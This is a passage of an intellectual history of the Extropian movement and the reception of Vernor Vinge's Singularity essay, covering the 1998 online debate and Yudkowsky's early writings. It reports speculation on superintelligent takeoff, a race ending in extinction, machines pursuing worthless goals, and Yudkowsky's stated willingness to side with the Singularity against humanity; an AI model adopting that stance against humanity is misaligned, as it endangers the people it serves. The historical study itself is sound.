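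O'Connor changed his name too. He said the new name stood for his goal, "always to improve, never to be static". IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, James Hughes's history of the movement, takes this explanation from Ed Regis's 1994 *Wired* profile of the Extropians.

The first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, came out in August or September 1988. More once gave the year as 1989, but in *Re: H. G. Wells* he thanked the subscriber who corrected him. According to *The Extropian Creed*, a critical essay on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website, they made 50 copies. Seventeen issues had come out by 1996, according to Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page with the contents of nearly all of them.

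In a lexicon of the movement, More (2001) credits Morrow with the word "extropy", meant as the opposite of entropy. It stood for intelligence, information, energy, life, opportunity and growth, all treated as things that could increase together. Diane Duane had already used the word in a 1983 *Star Trek* novel, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*.

More published several versions of the Extropian Principles in the magazine. One version had five principles: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Members remembered them by their initials, as "Best do it so!" The last principle was political. Most Extropians were libertarians and thought markets and voluntary associations could do most of what governments did.

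The mailing list started in 1991. More announced a nonprofit organisation, the Extropy Institute, in the magazine's ninth issue, probably in 1992, since the tenth is dated March 1993. Lifeboat Foundation puts the first conferences in 1992 as well, but Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* has the first one in Sunnyvale, California, in spring 1994. (It gives the dates as 20 April to 1 May. The first is almost certainly a misprint for 30 April, because the next three conferences each lasted two days.)

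### What they knew before the essay

*Lexicon of Terms*, a later transhumanist glossary, credits Mark Plus, a contributor to the magazine, with coining "Singularitarian" in 1991 as a word for people who believed in the Singularity. Alignment Forum also credits Plus, without giving a date, and adds that Eliezer Yudkowsky later gave the word a more activist meaning. If the glossary's date is right, the idea was familiar enough in this circle for its believers to have a name two years before the symposium.

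The Extropians learned of the Singularity mainly from a novel. Max More's lexicon credits the term to "Vernor Vinge, 1986", the year *Marooned in Realtime* came out, and the movement's FAQ says that Vinge popularised the concept in that book. Hal Finney, who wrote about electronic cash for *Extropy*, also first encountered the idea in the novel.

Other writers had already introduced the magazine's readers to related ideas. In the second issue, More, still writing as O'Connor, reviewed Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, a book about robots that surpass people and minds that move into computers. The eighth issue has reviews of *Unbounding the Future*, a book on nanotechnology that K. Eric Drexler wrote with two colleagues, and of *The Silicon Man*, a novel by Charles Platt, whose complaint about AI enthusiasts made Vinge commit himself to dates.

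In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Krieger, Forste and colleagues recommend ten books that cover the basics of Extropian thought. The list includes books by Drexler, Moravec, Richard Dawkins and Ayn Rand, but none by Vinge. But one of the two works of fiction is Marc Stiegler's *The Gentle Seduction*, which shares its title with the 1989 story that credits the Singularity to "Vernor and Vinge".

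So the idea in Vinge's talk was not new to the Extropians. The novel had not argued for it, because its characters never find out what happened to everyone, but the essay gave a cause, a mechanism and a range of dates.

The word "Singularity" was in print among the Extropians in the summer of 1993. *Traversable Wormholes* (Price, 1993), subtitled "A Post-Singularity Phase Change", discusses how civilisations might spread through the universe using tunnels in space-time. Its copyright date is June 1993, six months before *Whole Earth Review* printed Vinge's essay. Price notes that the paper later appeared in *Extropy* 11. He may have heard about Vinge's talk in Ohio, but he could just as easily have taken the term from the novel.

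### Two contributors at the symposium

Moravec and J. Storrs Hall, who both had papers in the NASA volume, were already writing for *Extropy*. Its ninth issue included Moravec's "Time Travel and Computing" and Hall's "Nanotechnology and Faith". Both men also appeared in the next issue, published the month of the symposium.

Moravec's piece in that issue was "Pigs in Cyberspace", which is also in NASA's proceedings. He had written it in May 1992 for a talk to the ALA, presumably the American Library Association. On 4 October Jason Asbahr, a Usenet reader in Houston, posted the text for people who had enjoyed a speech by the novelist Bruce Sterling to the same body. "Pigs in Cyberspace" (Moravec, 1993) reached Extropians the following March. Librarians, Usenet readers, Extropians and aerospace engineers all received much the same paper within two years.

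In part of *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagines AIs and transferred human minds earning their living in "something of a free market way", by trading their work for memory and processing time. Some act as banks, and others take commissions for arranging deals. Those that produce too little to support themselves shrink and disappear, or merge with other ventures. Extropians were already interested in software of this sort. Krieger and colleagues have an entry on "agoric computing", in which programs buy and sell a computer's resources instead of waiting in a queue for them.

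Hall had three pieces in the same issue, Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993), including one on computers built from molecular parts and a review of Drexler's *Nanosystems*. His symposium paper was about his utility fog of tiny robots, and *Extropy* published his two-part article on the same subject in issues 13 and 14. The Extropians' magazine therefore covered a subject that each man had in the NASA volume.

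Nothing by Vinge appeared in the Extropians' magazine. Reboil has no article under his name in issues 2 to 17, and no review of any of his books. The notice on the magazine version of his essay allowed only noncommercial copying, and the Extropians sold their magazine, so they might have needed his permission. Asking him would hardly have been difficult, though. They more likely left the essay out because many of their readers could find it elsewhere, but nobody involved seems to have explained why.

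Moravec gave the main speech at the Extropians' first conference in 1994. Either he or Hall could have told the group about Vinge's talk within days of the symposium. Moravec also kept a copy of the essay on his website. But there is no dated message in which either man recommends it to the Extropians, and the part of the record most likely to have contained one is missing.

### The missing years of the list

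The list was private at first. Harvey Newstrom, a subscriber, recalled that only paying members could join and that they were not allowed to copy messages to anyone else. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, explained that publishing the old messages would require permission from a great many people, so anything valuable in them was "essentially lost". He guessed that someone had once tried to sell the archive on an early online information market.

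Freeman passed on the address of a new public archive, which another subscriber had announced on 25 July 1996. It runs from the second half of 1996 into the early 2000s. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), which introduces a tool for exploring it, counts about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors. The archive of a successor list begins about a year and a half after this one ends.

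The earlier messages survived at least until 1999. When Yudkowsky heard that they had not been archived, he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. In *Re: Nextropians*, More replied, "Eliezer, relax!" and said that he had practically everything since the list began. He thought that at least two other people did too. None of them seems to have published the messages.

The gap covers the period when the essay first circulated, since it was presented, printed and put online between March 1993 and early 1994, while the list was private. No Extropian mention of it from 1993 to 1995 has been found, but that is very weak evidence that there was none. By October 1997, when the archive was public, subscribers were correcting each other's memories of the essay and sharing the address of a copy.

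The magazine is only a little easier to search. Deku-shrub (2017), in *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives*, pieced the run together from scattered sources because the Institute's website barely worked. A reader later scanned seven more issues, which left only the second missing. One of those scans may still contain a passing reference to Vinge's essay in an editorial or a letter.

### How the essay replaced the novel

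The glossaries are better evidence of how the essay gained its standing. More, the movement's founder, first published his lexicon around 1992 and last revised it properly in 1994. When he reissued it in December 2001, eight years after the symposium, he made only what he called a quick edit, and the entry for "Singularity" still had the date 1986, which credited the novel.

*Lexicon of Terms* has the same definition, word for word, but credits it to "Vernor Vinge, The Coming Technological Singularity, 1986". The essay dates from 1993, so the credit can't be right. Presumably somebody started from More's entry, which had only a name and a year, and added the title they associated with Vinge without checking that it matched the year. By then the essay had become the natural thing to cite. The mistake is a small example of how it came to get credit for ideas that readers had first met in Vinge's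 fiction.

The Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg kept a page of links on the Singularity. He seems to have updated it after the 1998 debate, because it includes Robin Hanson's collection of the comments. The page links to Vinge's essay as "Technological Singularity" and to a "Singularity Article" by Vinge that may be another copy. It lists *Marooned in Realtime* further down, with Vinge's other fiction.

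Sandberg also links to "Teknologisk Singularitet", a 1994 article in the Norwegian counterculture magazine *Gateavisa*. (Sandberg says it is in Danish.) The title is an exact translation of the one *Whole Earth Review* gave Vinge's essay, so the article may be a translation of the essay or a piece about him. Either way, the phrase had reached Scandinavia within about a year of the American printing.

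### A more cheerful Singularity

More's definition differs subtly from Vinge's. More describes a point or short period when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously", so that nobody can reliably imagine what comes afterwards. The acceleration would come from nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI "and perhaps uploading", which means transferring a personality from a brain to a computer.

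In Vinge's essay the cause is the creation of minds more intelligent than ours. More does not mention such minds, and AI is only one of his four technologies. Brand had also left them out when he introduced the essay to his readers. But the acceleration worried Brand, whereas in More's version people are steering it. By using the words "our" and "self-guided," More assumes an answer to a question that Vinge asks in his abstract and never resolves: "can events be guided so that we may survive?"

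It would be unfair to say that More simply misread Vinge, because the definition may be older than the essay, and Vinge's preferred route, Intelligence Amplification, is close to what the Extropians meant by self-transformation. But Vinge could not show that this route was safer, and the Extropians had adopted self-transformation as a principle.

The Extropians also expected more of the individual to survive than Vinge did. Max More defined posthumans as "potentially immortal, unlimited individuals" who would program and constitute themselves. Vinge doubted that a separate, lasting self would survive so much growth and merging. That doubt ought to have been one of the most troubling parts of the essay for a movement that valued personal freedom so highly.

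The Extropians' vocabulary was optimistic too. Moravec had called the transfer of a mind to a computer "downloading". Krieger and colleagues explain that Extropians preferred "uploading", because a download goes to a machine with less capacity, and nobody would choose that for their mind. In 1993 David Krieger coined "disasterbation" for idly fantasising about catastrophes without considering how likely they are or how to prevent them. Vinge had considered both, so the term didn't apply to him, but a group that wanted such a word was probably not looking for reasons to be afraid.

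*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) includes the capacity for improvement in its definition of extropy. Extropians also read pessimistic work and discussed particular dangers. They printed "Pigs in Cyberspace", which is bleaker than Vinge's essay about the prospects for anything recognisably human, and the twelfth issue has a forum on automated police and defence systems built with nanotechnology, with contributions from Drexler, Finney and Hanson. Their definitions of the Singularity, however, rarely include the possibility that it might itself be dangerous.

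### The Singularity as a peak

The FAQ defines the Singularity differently. Its argument begins with a feedback loop in which a new technology such as agriculture lets the population grow, a larger population has more brains at work, and so the next technology arrives sooner. This acceleration can't go on forever, because progress will slow as it approaches physical limits such as the speed of light, so there must be a time when progress is fastest. The writers call this the Singularity because it happens only once.

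This version requires neither superhuman minds nor a point beyond which the future cannot be predicted. A peak in the rate of progress could be quite gentle, and people might recognise it only when it was over. This version is much easier to defend than Vinge's claim, but it predicts very little, because any process that speeds up and later slows down has a fastest moment.

The writers then describe Vinge's Singularity as a horizon beyond which we can say nothing useful, and object that it would recede as we approached it. This misreads Vinge, who placed the horizon at a particular event, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. The date of that event does not move back as people get nearer to it. The objection would hold if the future were obscure only because it was far away, since we would then see further as time passed. The mistake is understandable, because the writers were working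 from the novel, which leaves the cause open.

For the date, the FAQ compares brains with computers bought for the same money:

- A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with 1,000 connections that can fire 1,000 times a second. Multiplied together, these give 10¹⁷ bits a second.
- A 300-megahertz chip that handles 64 bits at a time manages about 1.9 × 10¹⁰.
- For the cost of hiring one engineer, a company could buy about 100 complete PCs, or 2 × 10¹² bits a second.

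The brain is ahead by a factor of about 50,000. If the computing power that a given sum can buy doubles every two years, closing the gap takes sixteen doublings, or 32 years. The writers expected the world's combined human and machine brainpower to start rising steeply at that point.

The calculation uses 1998 computers, so it points to 2030, the last year in Vinge's range, but the FAQ gives 2035 as the most common guess. Like Vinge's forecast, the FAQ's relies on the trend in hardware and has the same difficulty, since a machine with a brain's raw speed is no use without the software to make it think. Unlike Vinge's essay, the FAQ compares the cost of the hardware with that of an engineer, so its date marks roughly when it would become cheaper to buy a mind's worth of computation than to hire a person.

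### Doubters

The Cypherpunk Timothy May, who thought that talk of the Singularity would put his friends off useful work, seems to have subscribed to the Extropians' list himself. In June 1994, Wilson (1994) forwarded statistics about that list to the Cypherpunks in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, and told "Tim" that it "sure has quieted down since your departure". If this was May, as seems very likely, he had left the Extropians' list only weeks before he complained to the Cypherpunks about the Singularity.

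Krieger and colleagues credit Tim May with arguing that nanotechnology would stall unless its developers found profitable uses for the intermediate steps. He called these "oases of profitability". In July he raised a similar economic objection to the Singularity.

The argument works better against nanotechnology. Drexler's molecular machines had few uses until somebody could build nearly the whole system, whereas since the 1960s computer makers had been selling each generation of chips to pay for the next. Artificial intelligence might be different if a half-intelligent program was worth nothing to anyone, but buyers would decide that.

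More's own doubts are difficult to date. *Lexicon of Terms* credits him with an alternative called a "Surge", a slower Singularity that would take months or years instead of hours or weeks. It might be slower because superhuman intelligence proved hard to develop, or because economics, culture and politics held it back. The entry has no year, and More's own 2001 lexicon doesn't include the word. No known objection by More predates the 1998 debate. A Surge is also a fairly mild objection, because a transformation of the world in two years would still be faster than most people could follow.

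Others in the movement joked about the Singularity. Sandberg quotes a mock glossary that calls it "the Techno-Rapture" and describes it as a black hole in the Extropian worldview, with gravity so intense that no light can be shed on what lies beyond. The joke is undated, so it may have come before or after Ken MacLeod's line about the Rapture for nerds. Sandberg thought the Singularity had no clear definition, and reported that some people dismissed the idea as "technocalyptic dreaming".

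### One subject among many

For most of the 1990s the Singularity was a minor part of what the Extropians published. Reboil lists about 175 articles, reviews and regular features in issues 2 to 17, and only two have the word in their titles: Price's paper on wormholes and the second half of an interview with David Ross in issue 13, "Souls, Cyberspace, Sins, & Singularity". There are far more pieces about neural networks, life extension, privately produced law and digital money.

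Hanson's "If Uploads Come First", also in issue 13, does not mention the Singularity in its title, but it is about a world in which people can copy minds into computers and would certainly have interested readers who followed the subject. The seven contributors to "Future Forecasts" in issue 15 included Drexler, More and the novelist Gregory Benford, but not Vinge.

The movement's advertising gives the same impression. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) describes the organisation to prospective members, who would pay $30 a year. More promises them anti-aging drugs, ways to increase intelligence, encryption, investment tips and advice on living without state control. Machine intelligence appears in a list of extras, after artificial wombs and the abolition of income tax, and the Singularity is not mentioned.

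Outside reporters also wrote about subjects other than the Singularity. The Observer (1995), which made the movement its cover story that March, says More and Morrow built their ideas around virtual reality, online communities and smart drugs, and describes More looking forward to brain implants. Like the remark about his name in *Wired*, these subjects concern what people might do to improve themselves. Journalists could photograph someone who had arranged to be frozen, but the Singularity gave them nothing similar to photograph.

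The conferences changed more quickly than the advertising. No session in 1994 or 1995 had the Singularity in its title. In August 1997 the third conference, in San Jose, included a panel called "AI Onset: Continuity or Singularity?", with Hanson, Marvin Minsky and three others. The organisers evidently saw enough disagreement among their speakers to fill a session. Drexler gave the main speech, "How to be Cautious and Conservative".

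Vinge first appears in the Institute's programmes in August 1999, with a talk called "The Near and the Far" at a conference on biotechnology.

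## The 1998 debate between Vinge and his critics

The economist Robin Hanson arranged for Vinge to debate his critics in writing in 1998, a year before Vinge spoke at an Extropian conference. Hanson had sat on the Extropians' 1997 panel about AI and the Singularity. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he complains that people had had thousands of conversations about the idea but ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one point.

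In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) told the Extropians' mailing list on 17 August that he had invited 34 people, including himself, to write up to 1,500 words on Vinge's singularity writings, and that 13 had done so. Vinge would answer them, and then anyone could join a two-week discussion on the list. Hanson set the dates in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19* (1998) and passed on Vinge's warning that his replies might be slow or brief because of school. The published selection contains 15 posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), six of them by Hanson or Vinge.

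In *Singularity discussion has begun*, Hanson (1998) asked people to work out what they were debating before debating it, and to give evidence rather than just state their beliefs.

The thirteen commentators came from more varied fields than the audience in Ohio. Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick wrote science fiction, and Benford was also a physicist. Michael Nielsen was a quantum theorist. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) lists Nick Bostrom's address as the philosophy department of the London School of Economics. Max More, the Extropians' co-founder, had also studied philosophy. The others were Hanson, Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Eliezer Yudkowsky. At least eight of the thirteen, however, had posted to the Extropians' list or helped run the movement, so most of Vinge's critics came from a circle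 that already took him seriously.

Hanson also invited I. J. Good, K. Eric Drexler, Hans Moravec and Freeman Dyson, all of whom Vinge cites in the essay, as well as Marvin Minsky and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long. None of the seven sent comments.

### Whether people could understand superhuman minds

In the past, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence. Vinge noticed that the 1998 critics more often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Several of them quoted a stronger version of the claim than the one in his 1993 essay. The phrase "completely unknowable", which Hanson and Nielsen both attacked, isn't in the essay and probably comes from an interview with Vinge.

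Vinge had compared humans trying to understand posthumans with goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson objected that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas humans have language and logic, which are general enough to describe minds very different from their own. He added that groups of people manage systems that no single member could understand. He expected the more distant future to be gradually harder to foresee, as it always had been, with no point beyond which people could foresee nothing. He was most annoyed by the word "unknowable", which he said had stopped many intelligent people from thinking past a certain point. Some of Vinge's fans scolded those who tried, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke these fans.

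Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. In that view, the conscious part of a superhuman being might be no deeper than a human mind but draw on a vast amount of unconscious work, like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge said that he, like his fans, enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the change came slowly, such speculation would be a matter of life and death.

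This is a large concession, because if something like a human made the final decisions, people might understand what it wanted even if they couldn't follow how it got its ideas.

Hal Finney (1998) criticized a similar analogy, that posthumans will be to humans as humans are to insects, which suggests that we could no more understand posthumans than an ant can understand a city. He argued that insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand humans is not a fair test. A fair test would be whether the abilities insects do have stop working when humans are involved.

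Insects have a built-in model of the world, which lets a butterfly find flowers and avoid predators. Finney argued that this model works fairly well for dealing with humans. Butterflies flee from large animals, including people trying to catch them, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived among humans. In the same way, people might be able to predict a few simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts.

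Finney's argument refutes the claim that nothing about posthumans would be predictable, but it is not very reassuring. A cockroach can run from a foot, but it cannot know that someone has called an exterminator. The insects that live successfully with people also had many generations to adapt, while others died out. If the Singularity took only days, humans would not have that time. Vinge does not answer Finney directly in the selected posts, but on 19 September he repeated that the change would very likely be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human.

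Nielsen argued that a prediction can be useful without being certain. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. He also argued that some limits would apply to any mind, however intelligent. Using only facts known since the 1920s, physicists proved in 1982 that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, so people can already work out some things that a superintelligence will never do. Vinge accepted this, although he had once suggested that any measurable goal a human could state might be achieved after the Singularity. Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about how politics or the economy would develop, which is what most people would want to know.

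Bostrom had a more serious objection to the strong claim. If nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to try to improve it, because any action might have any result. This is a difficulty for the essay, in which Vinge says people have some freedom to choose how the Singularity begins. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, so one way to predict the future was to ask what those people would want. He saw no reason why an intelligent machine would rebel in favour of some worthier goal. It might try to turn the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a machine.

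### How sudden the change would be

On 7 September, Hanson told the list that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", and that the central issue was now timing. He thought most people would agree that their descendants might create unimaginable minds if they had a billion years. But he wanted to know why Vinge expected superhuman machines within a few decades, and a world that was very difficult to imagine within a few years after that.

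In his replies, Vinge had mostly repeated the essay's argument that computers would run simulations much faster than people can in their heads. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the previous hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and that computers had become far faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress.

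Finney answered that computers might matter only after they passed some threshold. If the world's computing power grew to a billion times its brainpower, and programs could solve problems as well as people, then the ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor. Hanson replied that, even so, current trends suggested a doubling time of about two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario. But even at that rate, an economy would be 32 times as large after a decade, which would be a revolutionary change.

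In his written comment, Hanson had considered an engineer who keeps redesigning itself to be 1 per cent more intelligent. Suppose, for example, that the first improvement takes a month and the later ones are equally hard. Each improvement then takes slightly less time than the last, and an infinite number of them would take only 101 months, so the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in less than nine years. If each improvement is instead 1 per cent harder than the one before, the added intelligence only offsets the added difficulty, and every improvement takes a month. If the difficulty grows faster than that, progress slows.

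Hanson thought improvements usually do get harder, because people make the easiest ones first. Average IQ scores had risen at a steady rate for a century. Computers had made chip designers much more capable but had not accelerated Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Hanson's examples are good evidence about people with better tools but weaker evidence about designers that are themselves software, since someone could copy a successful one thousands of times. Sandberg (2009) reviewed models of the singularity and found that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth, and that copyable minds would make extremely rapid growth likely.

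Hanson did not rule out explosive growth either. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he describes an economy with a slow and a fast mode of growth, and suggests from historical trends that the switch to fast growth might come in about a century and a half. A new technology could bring the switch forward only by greatly raising the return on investment.

More was certain that human-level AI would arrive, but doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow or that it would change the world in days or weeks. A very fast mind would still have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money, and deal with slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. By 1998 More had concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." The co-founder of the Extropians had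 thus publicly rejected the Singularity as a forecast, though he thought it made a wonderful plot device.

Vinge spent most of his reply on a different possibility, that machines would never reach human level. He proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same small amount of effectiveness, and a millionfold increase would add only about twenty such amounts. Vinge didn't claim that this was true, but he suggested a way to tell. He would bet on the Counterpoint if programmers went on writing large systems as precise instructions, but thought the Singularity was probably coming if they turned to less predictable, more biological methods. The test was useful, since developers now train the most powerful AI systems as neural networks instead of writing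 out their behaviour line by line.

Vinge's answer on speed was much weaker. He referred More back to the argument about simulations and said he hoped for a slow transition because it would be far safer. He came closer to addressing More's point in his reply to Benford, who had argued that superhumans would still need power, supplies, and protection from the envious people they had left behind. Vinge thought the superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure, but More's objection was that building such things takes time.

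Sandberg asked whether a small group could use new technology to leave everyone else far behind. He thought this unlikely, because knowledge spreads, competitors work on the same problems, and a small group would lack some of the specialists it needed. The United States, for example, had not been able to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. Vinge, who in 1993 had used competition to explain why nobody could stop the Singularity, now described how it could make the outcome worse. He imagined a race between two states, each convinced that the first to achieve superintelligence would win for good. In the last hours of the race, both would take very big chances, and he said this "might be a real extinction event".

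### What Broderick and Yudkowsky defended

Broderick began his comment with the essay's sentences about the end of the human era, which the magazine had cut. Hanson and More both quoted the words "suddenly wakened", which the magazine had worded differently. All three were therefore using the NASA text or a copy close to it.

Broderick called the event "the Spike", after the shape of the curve of technological progress, and had already published a book with that title. He didn't insist on a date, and he regretted that the forecasts fell so close to those of religious prophets. He mainly defended the hope of a very long life. He said that people who claimed life would lose its sweetness without death were talking like prisoners who see no chance of escape. Vinge agreed, but again questioned, as he had in the essay, whether someone who lived that long could remain the same person.

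Yudkowsky went much further, writing that the Singularity was inevitable and good, and that he would side with it against humanity if he had to choose. His own guess had been exactly Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, and he had T-shirts reading "Singularity 2005", a year he called a target date.

Yudkowsky believed the Singularity would be good because superintelligent minds would be better than people at discovering what is right, and more likely to act on it. If the Singularity turned out to be evil, he thought, they would realise this and stop. His argument assumes that morality is a matter of fact and that intelligent beings care about it once they know it. He admitted that if morality was arbitrary, he could be "suicidally wrong". Bostrom's park benches illustrate how that could happen, since a machine might be extremely intelligent and still pursue a worthless goal.

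Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment, and said this was a reason to be careful about accepting it. He pointed out that many successful ideologies have included the claim that something is both good and inevitable, whether or not it was true. But he added that such a claim is sometimes right, and that people would have to watch what happened.

Hanson thought the most coherent argument for explosive growth came from Yudkowsky's website. Suppose researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and then computers take over the research. At double speed, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. This infinite series of doublings takes four years in total, at which point computing power becomes infinite.

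Hanson replied that the number of people had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time for computers had not fallen to match. He said no one would expect it to halve if twice as many people worked on computers the next year. Sullivan added that designers already used each generation of chips to help design the next, so the feedback in Yudkowsky's story was part of the existing trend. He saw no reason for it to become explosive.

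Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the story as an illustration, and that it left out nanotechnology and improvements in the quality of thought. His confidence came instead from his belief that he could create a transhuman mind within five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and an effort the size of the Manhattan Project. He gave Hanson no way to check this claim.

### Vinge's two points

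Vinge opened his replies by restating his position, which he repeated to the list on 16 September. He wrote that superhuman intelligence seemed "a plausible eventuality if our technical progress proceeds for another few years", and that its existence would produce "forms of progress that are qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Vinge still held that superhuman intelligence would cause the change, but he narrowed his claim in two ways. In 1993 he had written that people would have the means to create such minds within thirty years. In 1998 he called it plausible that someone would create them if progress continued. He also replaced the essay's opaque wall with a difference in how well people could understand what was happening, which he called the "mild form" of his claim.

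The restatement omits the end of the human era, the range of dates and the speed of the change. "Another few years" sounds sooner than thirty, but it doesn't commit him to a date. Vinge still believed the stronger claims, however. In the same post, he ranked the possibilities as he saw them on 15 September 1998. The most likely was a "very hard takeoff" arising from networks of many small computing devices. Next came no Singularity at all, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Intelligence Amplification, which he had thought in the essay was very likely the easier route, tied for third with a gentle change in which humanity and its machines gradually become one giant organism.

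Vinge also told several of the critics that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. McCluskey had complained that the word "singularity" encouraged people to expect this, and proposed "the transcendence" instead. Vinge agreed that this was probably the greatest weakness of his term, and he liked the alternative, except that people might associate it with religion. He kept "singularity", though, and was still explaining in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) that a singularity is not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite.

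Hanson replied to the restatement with "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept and an analysis to support it, but Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when there were superhumans. Hanson said that Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing were separate from this concept, and that Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them. This is a little harsh, because Vinge had given a reason to expect rapid change and had said what evidence would count against a Singularity. But he never explained how much faster progress would become, or why money, experiments and institutions would not slow it down.

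### How many meanings the word had

Hanson had asked about Vinge's concept in particular to avoid what he called an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". The word's meaning had already been disputed in September 1997, when Dan Clemmensen told the list that he used "Singularity" as Vinge did, for the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom objected that a Singularity would then depend on the observer, because there would be none for anyone who found a way to make a meaningful prediction, even if the world changed just as dramatically.

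In his comment, Bostrom separated three claims that people combined under the word "singularity": that progress would become almost vertical, that someone would create superintelligence, and that nobody could predict what came next. Any of these could be true without the others. Broderick reported Sandberg's list, which was different: a transformation into something more than human, a peak after which progress slows, and a horizon beyond which people can't predict.

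Sullivan argued that the Singularity had already happened, since companies build airliners that no single person can fully understand. Vinge recalled that someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference had made much the same argument. Michael Lorrey thought the Singularity would never happen, because people would grow more intelligent as they approached it and would always see a new horizon ahead. Vinge accepted that an enhanced person might see it that way, but doubted that it would still be the same person. He said that an embryo becomes a child, but nobody would normally describe the child as an embryo that has developed a bit further.

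Yudkowsky parodied the debate in the style of the King James Bible. In it, the Singularity appears to each expert in turn, and each describes it in the terms of his own field. Vinge the mathematician sees a breakdown of models, Drexler sees control over matter, and Hanson sees a breach of the laws of economics. The parody is fair to the participants, including Yudkowsky himself, who appears as a lover of intelligence. Porter said he had settled the remaining questions by flipping a coin.

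The Extropians published the debate in their web magazine, *Extropy Online*. Chislenko (1998) announced it on 4 November, calling the Singularity an interesting "extropian concept" but crediting Vinge with suggesting it. He also described the Singularity as a black hole in the Extropian worldview, so the mock glossary's joke was already circulating.

In 2013, *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted eight of the thirteen comments, but not Yudkowsky's, under the title *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Yudkowsky and Hanson kept arguing about how suddenly AI would transform the world, and Yudkowsky's institute collected a later round as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson uses "singularity", the word he had earlier tried to define, for a break in economic growth like those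 that came with farming and industry.

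## Books, websites and organisations that took up the essay, 1996–2005

Most of the people who debated Vinge in 1998 already knew his work well. Over the next few years, a much larger public heard about the Singularity, usually from writers who had theories or plans of their own. Some of these writers had learned of the idea from Vinge's fiction, and at least one wrote about the same fears without mentioning Vinge.

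### Yudkowsky's "Interim Meaning of Life"

On 18 November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen, announced two new web pages to the Extropians' mailing list and recommended them to everyone on Earth (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites*). In one of them, "Staring Into The Singularity", he argued that minds more intelligent than ours would be utterly incomprehensible and that discussing life after the Singularity was futile. He also gave readers a goal, which he called the "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

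Vinge gave no such advice in the 1993 essay. He thought nobody could prevent the Singularity, but admitted that he would be more comfortable if it were a thousand years away instead of twenty.

Ten days after the announcement, Yudkowsky wrote an open letter to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. The recipient's name is missing from the surviving copy, but Yudkowsky asks whether this person had invented web pages. He complained that other Extropians had talked about contacting the recipient but none had.

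The letter has a six-line introduction to the Singularity, based on computers doubling in power every eighteen months. If computers did the research themselves, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, as in the argument on Yudkowsky's website that Robin Hanson later criticised. Computing power would then become infinite after three years. Yudkowsky estimated that a brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second and that computers had reached 10¹². Closing that gap would take sixteen to seventeen doublings, or about 25 years. Adding the last three years gives roughly 2025, the date in the letter.

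In the letter, Yudkowsky told the recipient that human history would end in less than thirty years. This sounds like Vinge's abstract, but he doesn't mention Vinge. He also called his own arguments "totally implausible" for two reasons. They were too optimistic because exponential growth runs into limits (a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world after four days), and too pessimistic because researchers, unlike bacteria, can think.

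In *Whose fault are the infinities?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the list whether he had been the first to suggest that this process might go to infinity. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had already published a very similar argument in 1985. Yudkowsky credited the general idea of feedback to I. J. Good and to Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, but again left out the 1993 essay.

Yudkowsky, who did most to turn Vinge's forecast into a cause, found it in a book of stories. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) says he borrowed Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library. On page 47 he read a sentence in which Vinge predicts that human history will reach "a kind of singularity". His first thought was that Vinge was right, and his second was that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. He published "Staring Into The Singularity" a few months later.

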